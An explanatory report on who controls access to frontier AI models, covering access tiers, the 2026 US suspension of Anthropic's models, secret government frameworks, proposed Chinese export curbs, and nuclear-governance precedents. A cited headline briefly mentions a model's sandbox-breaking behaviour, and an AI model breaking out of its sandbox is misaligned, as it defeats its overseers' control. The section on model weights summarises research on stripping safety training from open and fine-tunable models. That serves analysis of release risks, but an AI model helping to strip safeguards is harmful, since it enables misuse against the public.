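# Government and international control of access to advanced AI: who would govern it and who would benefit

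## What does it mean to control access to advanced AI?

Control of access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means deciding who may use the most capable models, which versions they may use, and for what purposes. The companies that build the models have made most of these decisions so far, but governments now make some of them. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off access to its newest models, and the public version became available again on 1 July, according to The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026). Companies, scholars and heads of government have also proposed international bodies that would make such decisions for many countries.

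### Models and their weights

The models in question are general-purpose, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as able to perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. A single model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change quickly. In December 2026 they include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

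Developers train a model by using many chips to process huge amounts of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's output. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute (chips and data centres) can run the model without the developer's involvement.

Most frontier developers keep their models' weights private and sell a closed service, in which the model runs on computers the developer controls and users receive only its answers. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so users can run their own copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what the host of a closed service can do after launch: monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, change the safeguards, bar a customer, or shut the model down. The developer has none of these controls over a downloaded copy, because the copy needs no connection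 to the developer, who may not know it exists.

Safeguards built into a model's weights are not a reliable means of control after release, because users can remove them. Toh and Jain cite an experiment by Lermen and colleagues, who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of compute. Llama 2 dates from 2023, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still rests on the premise that users can remove safeguards fairly easily and that the risks spread irreversibly after release. Testing the original model therefore reveals little about the altered copies. Closed models are also vulnerable. Other researchers removed one closed model's protections through the service that lets customers retrain it, although in such cases the provider can notice and withdraw the customer's access.

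### Where access can be controlled

The earliest point of control is the supply of chips. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, note that a handful of countries develop the advanced chips and systems, so their governments can refuse exports to everyone else. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, some of which compare chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed to build a bomb. One of these works is O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, whose member states would regulate frontier development at home, share the benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from states that stayed out. This is a form of conditional access, in which countries or companies receive AI technology only while they meet agreed rules. Hatz also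 reports the long-standing objection that a club of advanced states can reinforce the division between countries that have the technology and countries that lack it. Chip controls are also blunt, because they affect who can build or run a large model but don't determine which citizens may use it.

Developers control training, and governments regulate it by setting computing thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A 2023 US order, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Toh and Jain would treat such numbers only as a floor, because better methods keep producing more capable models from the same amount of computing. The thresholds also impose duties on developers without determining whom they may serve.

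The next point of control is release, when the developer decides when to offer the model and in what form, usually after testing it for dangerous abilities. Under an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, US agencies can get access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release if the developer agrees, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). For an open-weight model, release is the last point at which anyone can refuse access.

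Access to a closed service can be controlled at two further points, one of which is the named user. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI in April 2026 as moving away from restricting what its models can do and toward checking who gets the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI now asks applicants for its security programme, Daybreak, about their organisation and the defensive work they plan, and states that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees approval. Once OpenAI approves a customer, an administrator there must still switch on the extra abilities for particular staff or projects. A government can override both the developer and the customer. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reported that during the June suspension the US Commerce Secretary cleared trusted cyber defenders to use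 Anthropic's restricted model while the public version stayed off.

The last point is the permitted use. Contracts set some of the limits. For example, OpenAI's approved security users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. Software sets the rest. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. Flagged requests went to an older, weaker model, and the user received a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and accepted that they would stop some harmless requests. Five months later, it recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Many people thus gained wider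 access because a company adjusted a filter, without any change in law or any application from users.

### One model in four versions

Developers combine the last two points into access tiers, which are groups of users who get the same model, version and conditions. Suppose a company sells a frontier model called Heron in four versions, and four people ask it about the same program, which controls the valves at a city waterworks.

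A programming student using the public version of Heron can ask how this kind of software works and have Heron check her code for mistakes and fix them. If she asks for a working attack that would open the valves from outside, the filter sends her request to an older model, which gives a general answer.

An analyst at the waterworks has proved his identity and employer, and uses the verified version of Heron. He can give it a malicious file from one of the pump computers, find out what the file did and check that a repair holds, but Heron still refuses to write the attack.

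The waterworks has also hired a testing firm that is a trusted partner, an organisation that the developer or a government has approved to use a model before the public or instead of it. Heron writes the attack for the firm and runs it against a copy of the plant's network, so that the engineers can fix the weakness it exploits. The developer keeps a record of the requests, and the contract forbids using Heron against any other target.

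The fourth user works for an intelligence agency and reaches Heron through a classified network. She gives it secret reports on a foreign group that has been probing the waterworks, and Heron analyzes material that the other versions would decline to handle. The law and her agency's orders determine what else she may do with Heron, and the developer might not see any of her use.

AI companies already control access in several ways. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, but only vetted organisations can use it for security or biology work that Fable blocks. OpenAI has standard access, then Daybreak Blue, then Daybreak Red, and requires further approval for its GPT-6 Cyber model. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes versions for government users that refuse less when they handle classified information.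 Only people who work in classified environments can use them, according to a company statement in The Washington Times (2025). Outsiders cannot always learn who has access to a tier. Fortune (2026) reported that the small group with the full security abilities of GPT-6 Astra included the US government, and that OpenAI declined to name the other organisations.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced hacking requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting round a login, at different access tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Part of that jump comes from extra training, since GPT-5.6-Cyber is a specialised model built on Sol, not Sol with a filter removed. The test understates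 what Blue users gain because it leaves out the work Blue is for, such as analysing malware. But it shows that verified users can get little more help than the public on the most sensitive tasks. The effect of Blue approval also varies by model. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but Blue users of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra get the standard safeguards.

Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access, with independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, deciding which tier a system belongs in. Anyone could use small models for learning, even anonymously. Stronger models for research and business would require registration as their power rose, and only vetted organisations with a legitimate need could use models at or near the frontier. A system would go in the highest tier indicated by any of four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it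 works in, and its declared use and safety record. This would restrict the public more than Anthropic currently does, because Fable subscribers can now use a frontier model, with some subjects blocked, and would lose that access under the proposal.

### Why people want access restricted, and why they want it spread

The case for restricting access starts from dual use, meaning that the same ability can help both defenders and attackers. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. A criminal with the same model could have kept the flaws secret and exploited them. In biology, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill helps in designing harmless viruses that carry gene therapies, but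 it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

One argument for spreading access to advanced AI is that people without it miss out on its benefits. Toh and Jain oppose open weights at the frontier, but acknowledge that open weights support research that others can check, models adapted to neglected languages, and income for firms other than the few incumbents. Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than 50% of people use AI in some countries, but probably fewer than 10% do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Such gaps lead to calls for benefit sharing, which means any arrangement that passes AI's gains, or use of the models, to people who did not build them. People also want access to protect themselves from those who already have the technology. OpenAI argues for widening Daybreak on the grounds that defenders need strong models before attackers use them at scale. *International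 AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) summarises AI researcher Jeremy Howard's view that central control over frontier models would favour the companies that are already powerful and the criminals willing to steal from them.

Much of this dispute is about whether attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere, through theft or open weights. If they cannot, a restriction gives defenders time to fix weaknesses, but if they can, it mostly weakens the defenses of people who obey it.

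### What kind of body would decide

A governing board is the group of people or states with the power to make an international organisation's binding decisions, so an expert panel that only advises is not one. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. Its member states meet once a year in a General Conference, while its Board of Governors oversees operations all year. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman has proposed that an AI agency divide the work in the same way.

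Many proposed AI institutions would have no say over who gets access to advanced AI. Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models by function. An institution's function largely determines whether it would decide who gets access.

| Model | What the body does | Existing example | Would it decide who gets access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes shared facts for governments | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | No |
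| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Helps states agree on informal rules | G7, G20 | No |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules, sometimes certifies countries | International Civil Aviation Organization | Indirectly, through certification |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Bans, licenses, inspects | IAEA safeguards | Yes, by refusing permission |
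| Stabilisation and emergency response | Warns of crises and coordinates the response | Financial Stability Board | Usually not |
| International joint research | Pools money and scientists | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Only if it has a monopoly |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Supplies a technology to those without it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Yes, directly |

How far a proposal would control access depends on its design. Under a plan by Trager and colleagues, an international organisation would certify countries whose AI oversight met its standards, and members would put up trade barriers against the rest. The organisation would not rule on individual users, but companies in an uncertified country would lose markets. A joint laboratory modelled on CERN would leave everyone free to build models elsewhere, but Miotti's proposed Multilateral AGI Consortium would run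 the world's only advanced AI facility, under a global ban on large projects outside it, and would release only what it had shown to be safe. Even an emergency body, such as the stability board that Bremmer and Suleyman propose, might control access by censoring uploads of highly dangerous models.

One organisation can also combine several functions, as the IAEA does by inspecting nuclear programmes and running a bank of nuclear fuel. Klein and Patrick instead expect AI to be governed by overlapping institutions, with none in charge of the others. A poorer country might then qualify for subsidised use of a model under one body's rules but be refused the chips to run it under another's. Klein and Patrick see this as a drawback, because scattered authority leaves gaps and makes governments harder to hold to account.

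## Who decides today who may use the strongest models?

Developers make most of the decisions about who may use the strongest models, but the US government can overrule them, and China's government has begun to limit what its own companies send abroad. This division took shape between April and December 2026, starting when Anthropic declined to put one of its models on general sale.

### Project Glasswing

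In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too risky to distribute widely because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic offered it to about 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a model as capable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco and JPMorganChase. All the launch partners are large US companies except the Linux Foundation, which is a non-profit.

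On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the newcomers came from more than 15 countries and from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic worked with the US government on the expansion, but wrote the criteria and chose the members itself.

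A place on the list was valuable. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some members found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July. The members supplied that count, and Anthropic has not published how many of the flaws were serious or how many now have a fix. The consultancy Booz Allen said one of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight live systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months.

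Anthropic did not intend to keep the group this small. It expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such abilities, and that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It limited access because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to offer those abilities to everyone.

### The executive order of 2 June

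The US government already saw some models early. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary agreements from 2024, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards so its staff can look for national security risks, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. The agreements covered testing and gave officials no say in who could use a model.

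President Trump withdrew an earlier version of his 2 June order over worries that it would hurt US competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days of government access, while the signed order asks for up to 30. The signed order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a four-step procedure, at least on paper.

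1. Federal agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret test of how well AI models can carry out advanced hacking tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
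4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public waits behind two groups. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model with dangerous abilities in biology but ordinary ones in security would fall outside the procedure. Under the order, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order contains no criteria for choosing one partner over another. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so an organisation left off the list could not use the order to challenge the decision. A separate provision directs the Department of Homeland Security to help smaller bodies, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

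Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing an AI model. Developers can therefore refuse steps three and four, but not step two. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said in remarks quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA decides the label by a test the developer can neither see nor contest. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) find no penalty in the order for refusing, but warn that a company that stays out could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner.

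The ban on licensing limits only what officials may do under that one section. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, ten days later.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners.

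At 5:21pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models remained available. The government cited national security, because officials feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards.

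Anthropic obeyed the directive and objected to it the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specifics and officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company argued that the weakness was narrow, that other public models could do the same work, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Anthropic was defending its own product, and by its account the letter gave no technical case that outsiders could compare with the company's. It later added that CAISI researchers, who had tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension, agreed that both versions were extremely strong.

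The directive named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not the older Mythos Preview, and some early partners kept that model. Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos confirmed they still had it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received an invitation to join Glasswing before the directive but then learned it would get no access. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who kept the preview. The Next Web concludes that access followed the export rule rather than any judgement of merit, and that the order in effect left a private vendor to decide individual cases. Even within the US government, parts of the NSA reportedly lost Mythos 5.

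The first reversal came on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce dropped its licence requirement only after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists what the company promised:

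- early access for government testers to major new models and their safeguards
- prompt reports to officials about misuse and ways round the safeguards
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a voluntary security standard for the industry

Anthropic also trained a stricter filter, which blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Fable 5 was therefore slightly more restricted when users regained access. The company called for binding rules that treat all frontier developers alike, and hoped its arrangements might become the start of a template for global coordination.

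Mythos 5 took longer to reach users abroad. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners when the controls ended, and in July Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* described the model as available only to selected US organisations. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises other companies to consider whether they need controls that check their users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreign nationals.

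### OpenAI's list of approved partners

While Anthropic's models were off, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

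OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a limited preview. Accounts differ on how far officials controlled the list of customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers first had to get clearance from the US government. OpenAI's own announcement described a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which is a weaker step than asking the government to approve each one. OpenAI did not publish a procedure that would show which of these happened.

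The company openly opposed making such a process the long-term default, according to the German broadcaster DW. The limits ended after about two weeks, and GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July. A White House official then disputed that the administration had approved anything. In a statement carried by Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

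This is a correct reading of the June order. But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after its main rival had lost its two newest models overnight, which gave it strong reasons to agree to a voluntary limit. Bove makes a similar point about Anthropic, whose plans to go public would suffer from the risk that the government might switch off its models again.

| Dates in 2026 | What the public could use | What selected organisations could use | Who set the limits |
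|---|---|---|---|
| Early April to 1 June | Older Anthropic models | Mythos Preview, about 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| 2 to 8 June | Older Anthropic models | Mythos Preview, expanding to about 200 organisations | Anthropic |
| 9 to 12 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| 12 to 26 June | Neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview for some early partners, including Cisco and Dragos | Commerce Department, then Anthropic case by case |
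| 26 to 30 June | Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 | Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and agencies; GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners | Commerce Department for Mythos 5; OpenAI, at White House request, for GPT-5.6 |
| 1 to 8 July | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 for approved US organisations; GPT-5.6 for its preview partners | Anthropic and OpenAI, with the government |
| From 9 July | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 | Mythos 5 for approved US organisations | Anthropic and OpenAI, with the government |

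### The framework that nobody outside may read

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline but declined to reveal the framework's contents. The Next Web reported that the test and the threshold for a covered model were classified, while the framework was unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

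*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials reviewed the document in Washington the next day with a group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country "can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Officials have an obvious reason to keep the hacking test secret, since publishing it would show developers what to train for and attackers what the government fears. That reasoning applies less clearly to the rules for choosing partners, which affect hospitals, banks and software firms that want to know how to apply.

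The framework was still unpublished in September, when a coalition of groups asked the White House to release it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs the text while it writes its own rules for frontier AI, and that the public must be able to oversee how the government reviews models. Developers meanwhile kept showing models to officials before launch. Google, for instance, announced on 21 July that it had done so with 3.5 Flash Cyber, a security model.

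### China's limits on its own models

Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so Beijing's decisions affect users who have never had an account with an American developer. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that officials had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. The talks covered closed and open-weight models, possibly including unreleased ones. The American restrictions were part of the background. Chinese officials feared that the United States could use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software, according to Reuters reporting carried by Outlook India.

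A formal proposal followed on 16 October. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a large model that met any one of three tests:

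- Its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the figure in the rescinded US order of 2023.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

No Chinese model was thought to have passed the first test by 20 October, because China is short of compute and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of the required amount. Only four passed the second, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The third could cover many more, because the draft names no ranking body and a high rank on a single measure might be enough. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule that covers only models trained on "important data", a category that Chinese regulators define broadly. The ministry gave safety as its reason, citing the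 danger that non-state attackers could use the technology against critical infrastructure, defence industries or government systems.

The draft treats a model's weights and its online service differently. The restrictions would not cover overseas use through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), according to a social media account tied to the state broadcaster, whose explanation is summarised in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export. A hospital in Kenya could thus keep using a Chinese chatbot online, but the developer might need a licence before the hospital could install its own copy of the next large model. In June the US government had done roughly the opposite, barring foreigners from a service whose weights never left Anthropic's control. China would not exempt all online services,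 however. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists large models offered as services after training on the country's "core data" among the technologies that China would prohibit outright.

The rules would not cover weights already on the internet, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the draft becomes final. The government has promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for later open-weight releases, but has not decided how they will work.

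The announcement immediately required exporters to register transfers of any of the 40 technologies with the Ministry of Commerce until the revised list comes into force. Exporters must state on the registration form who will receive the technology and for what purpose, so Beijing is collecting a record of foreign users before it decides which exports to license. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, which suggests that registration has not so far worked as a ban. Public comments closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the new list as a proposal.

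### The rules in force in December

The United States still has no general licence requirement for releasing a frontier model. The June order remains voluntary for developers, apart from the NSA's designation. The Commerce Department retains the export powers it used against Anthropic.

A newer agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, concerns whether models behave as intended and leaves each developer to choose its customers. President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it at the end of September. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promised to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of its board in charge of the results. CNA's *US administration officials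 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to aim to convene the board committees by 31 January 2027.

Anthropic has used that freedom to admit more organisations to Mythos 5.2. They apply through one verification programme for security work and another for the life sciences. According to Help Net Security, companies with an enterprise subscription can also use the model without going through the security programme, inside a product that scans their code. On 1 December unwire.hk reported that Mythos 5.2 had become available on Amazon's cloud service for US government work. Public-sector security teams there must pass Anthropic's verification and meet additional eligibility rules, and approved customers may use the model on material covered by US arms-export law.

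## What did the nuclear agency share, and who kept the weapons?

Most plans for an international AI board draw on the governance of atomic energy. In 2023 Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI called for an oversight body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Hatz finds that nuclear models dominate among proposals that deal with catastrophic risk. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic work, but the Soviet Union refused. The IAEA, founded in 1957, could at first inspect only projects it had helped or that states had opened to it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then obliged most countries to accept inspection, while five kept their weapons.

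### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the second most senior official at the US State Department, endorsed a report based on the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's ideas. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the report proposed an international body with a worldwide monopoly over most major areas of atomic energy. It left out enforcement because its drafters did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to negotiate at the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the plan and added punishments for violations.

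*The Baruch Plan* (1946), Bernard Baruch's speech of 14 June, divided atomic work according to how dangerous it was. An International Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, manage every plant that made bomb material in dangerous quantities, and do all research on atomic explosives. With a licence, nations and their citizens could run research reactors, make radioactive tracers and generate some power. The Authority would lease them fuel that it had treated to make it harder to use in a bomb.

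The monopoly was meant to make inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, anyone else running one would already be in violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what they intended to do with it. Baruch also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic research, because he thought an agency that fell behind could not recognise misuse. He conceded that the line between dangerous and harmless work was not fixed, and asked for it to be revised constantly as scientists made new discoveries.

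Baruch proposed penalties for illegally possessing a bomb or bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without a licence. Under the UN Charter, any of five powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto a punishment in the Security Council. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for these penalties. He estimated that a state might build a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

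The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different treaty five days later. Both governments said they wanted to abolish the bomb, but they disagreed on the order of the steps.

| | American plan | Soviet draft |
|---|---|---|
| First | A treaty creates the Authority, and its inspections and penalties begin to work | A convention bans the use, production and storage of atomic weapons |
| Next | Production of bombs stops, states dispose of existing ones, and the Authority receives full technical knowledge | States destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violators within six |
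| Left for later | The dates of each stage | Inspection and other controls |

The American sequence would have opened Soviet mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still held the only bombs. The Soviet sequence would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, which it was.

In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), Gromyko called the proposed Authority a "sort of international trust" that American monopolies would run. He also complained that Baruch had given a detailed programme for inspecting raw materials but no date for inspecting the plants that made nuclear fuel. By his account, the Soviet Union had proposed in 1947 that inspectors enter all such plants as soon as a convention took effect. American officials doubted his good faith from the start. In *The Ambassador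 in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow called the original Soviet offer "thoroughly disingenuous" and said it was designed to obscure the question of inspection. Soviet records, collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, support some of that suspicion. They show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable.

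The UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted the American principles on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that Gromyko accepted majority voting for the agency's routine inspections but would not give up the veto over punishment. The commission's vote helps explain why, since the Soviet Union could expect to lose in a body that decided by majority. The commission's report went on to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and the plan had failed by early 1947. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They expect rivals to react the same way to any AI plan that locks in one country's lead.

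### An agency with narrower powers

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would allocate nuclear material to peaceful uses. The statute of that agency, the IAEA, took effect on 29 July 1957 and, with amendments, still governs it. The statute does not create a monopoly or ban weapons. A member that wants a reactor can ask for fuel, equipment and experts, and the agency's Board of Governors weighs the project's usefulness and safety, whether the member could get help elsewhere, and the special needs of "under-developed areas". In return, the member promises not to use the help for any military purpose and accepts inspection. The promise covers only that help, so a member that built a bomb entirely with its own materials would not break it. Under the statute, the agency can inspect other activities only if the states concerned request it.

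To account for the nuclear material covered by an agreement, inspectors can visit any place and see any data they need, at any time. They can also question anyone who handles the material. Most of this work is bookkeeping, in which inspectors compare how much material arrived, how much the plant used or produced, and how much remains. The agency can examine the design of a plant, demand operating records and approve the method for reprocessing used fuel. Officials of the host country may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them.

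Inspectors report violations to the agency's Director General, who passes the reports to the Board. The Board must tell the state to correct the violations, and inform all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not comply, the Board can cut off assistance and demand the return of materials and equipment. The annual General Conference, where every member has one vote, can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights by a two-thirds majority if the Board recommends it. Harsher measures are up to the Security Council, where the five powers can still protect themselves and their friends with the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish.

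### How states get a seat on the Board

The Board has 35 members, 13 of whom do not face election. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, plus the most advanced member in each of the eight world regions not represented among the ten. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two years: five from Latin America, four each from Western Europe and Africa, three from Eastern Europe, two from the Middle East and South Asia, one each from South East Asia and the Pacific and from the Far East, and two from a choice of regions. An elected member cannot serve consecutive terms, but a designated member can stay for as long as the Board keeps choosing it.

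Each member has one vote and none has a veto. A simple majority decides most questions, and the budget needs two-thirds. If all 35 members vote, the 13 designated states need five others for a simple majority. They have an advantage because they are always on the board and help choose who holds the designated seats the next year.

Governments argued from the beginning over who would control the agency's Board, a dispute that *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces through the agency's archives. At the drafting talks in 1956, the Indian delegate warned that a Board controlled by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it. Belgium, then a leading uranium producer, answered that there would be no agency without the producers. In 1961 the Soviet Union complained of an "automatic voting majority" for Western countries and argued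 for equal thirds of socialist, capitalist and neutral states. African countries objected that they had too few seats. In 1977 they made up 23% of the agency's members (25 of 109) but held 15% of the Board's seats.

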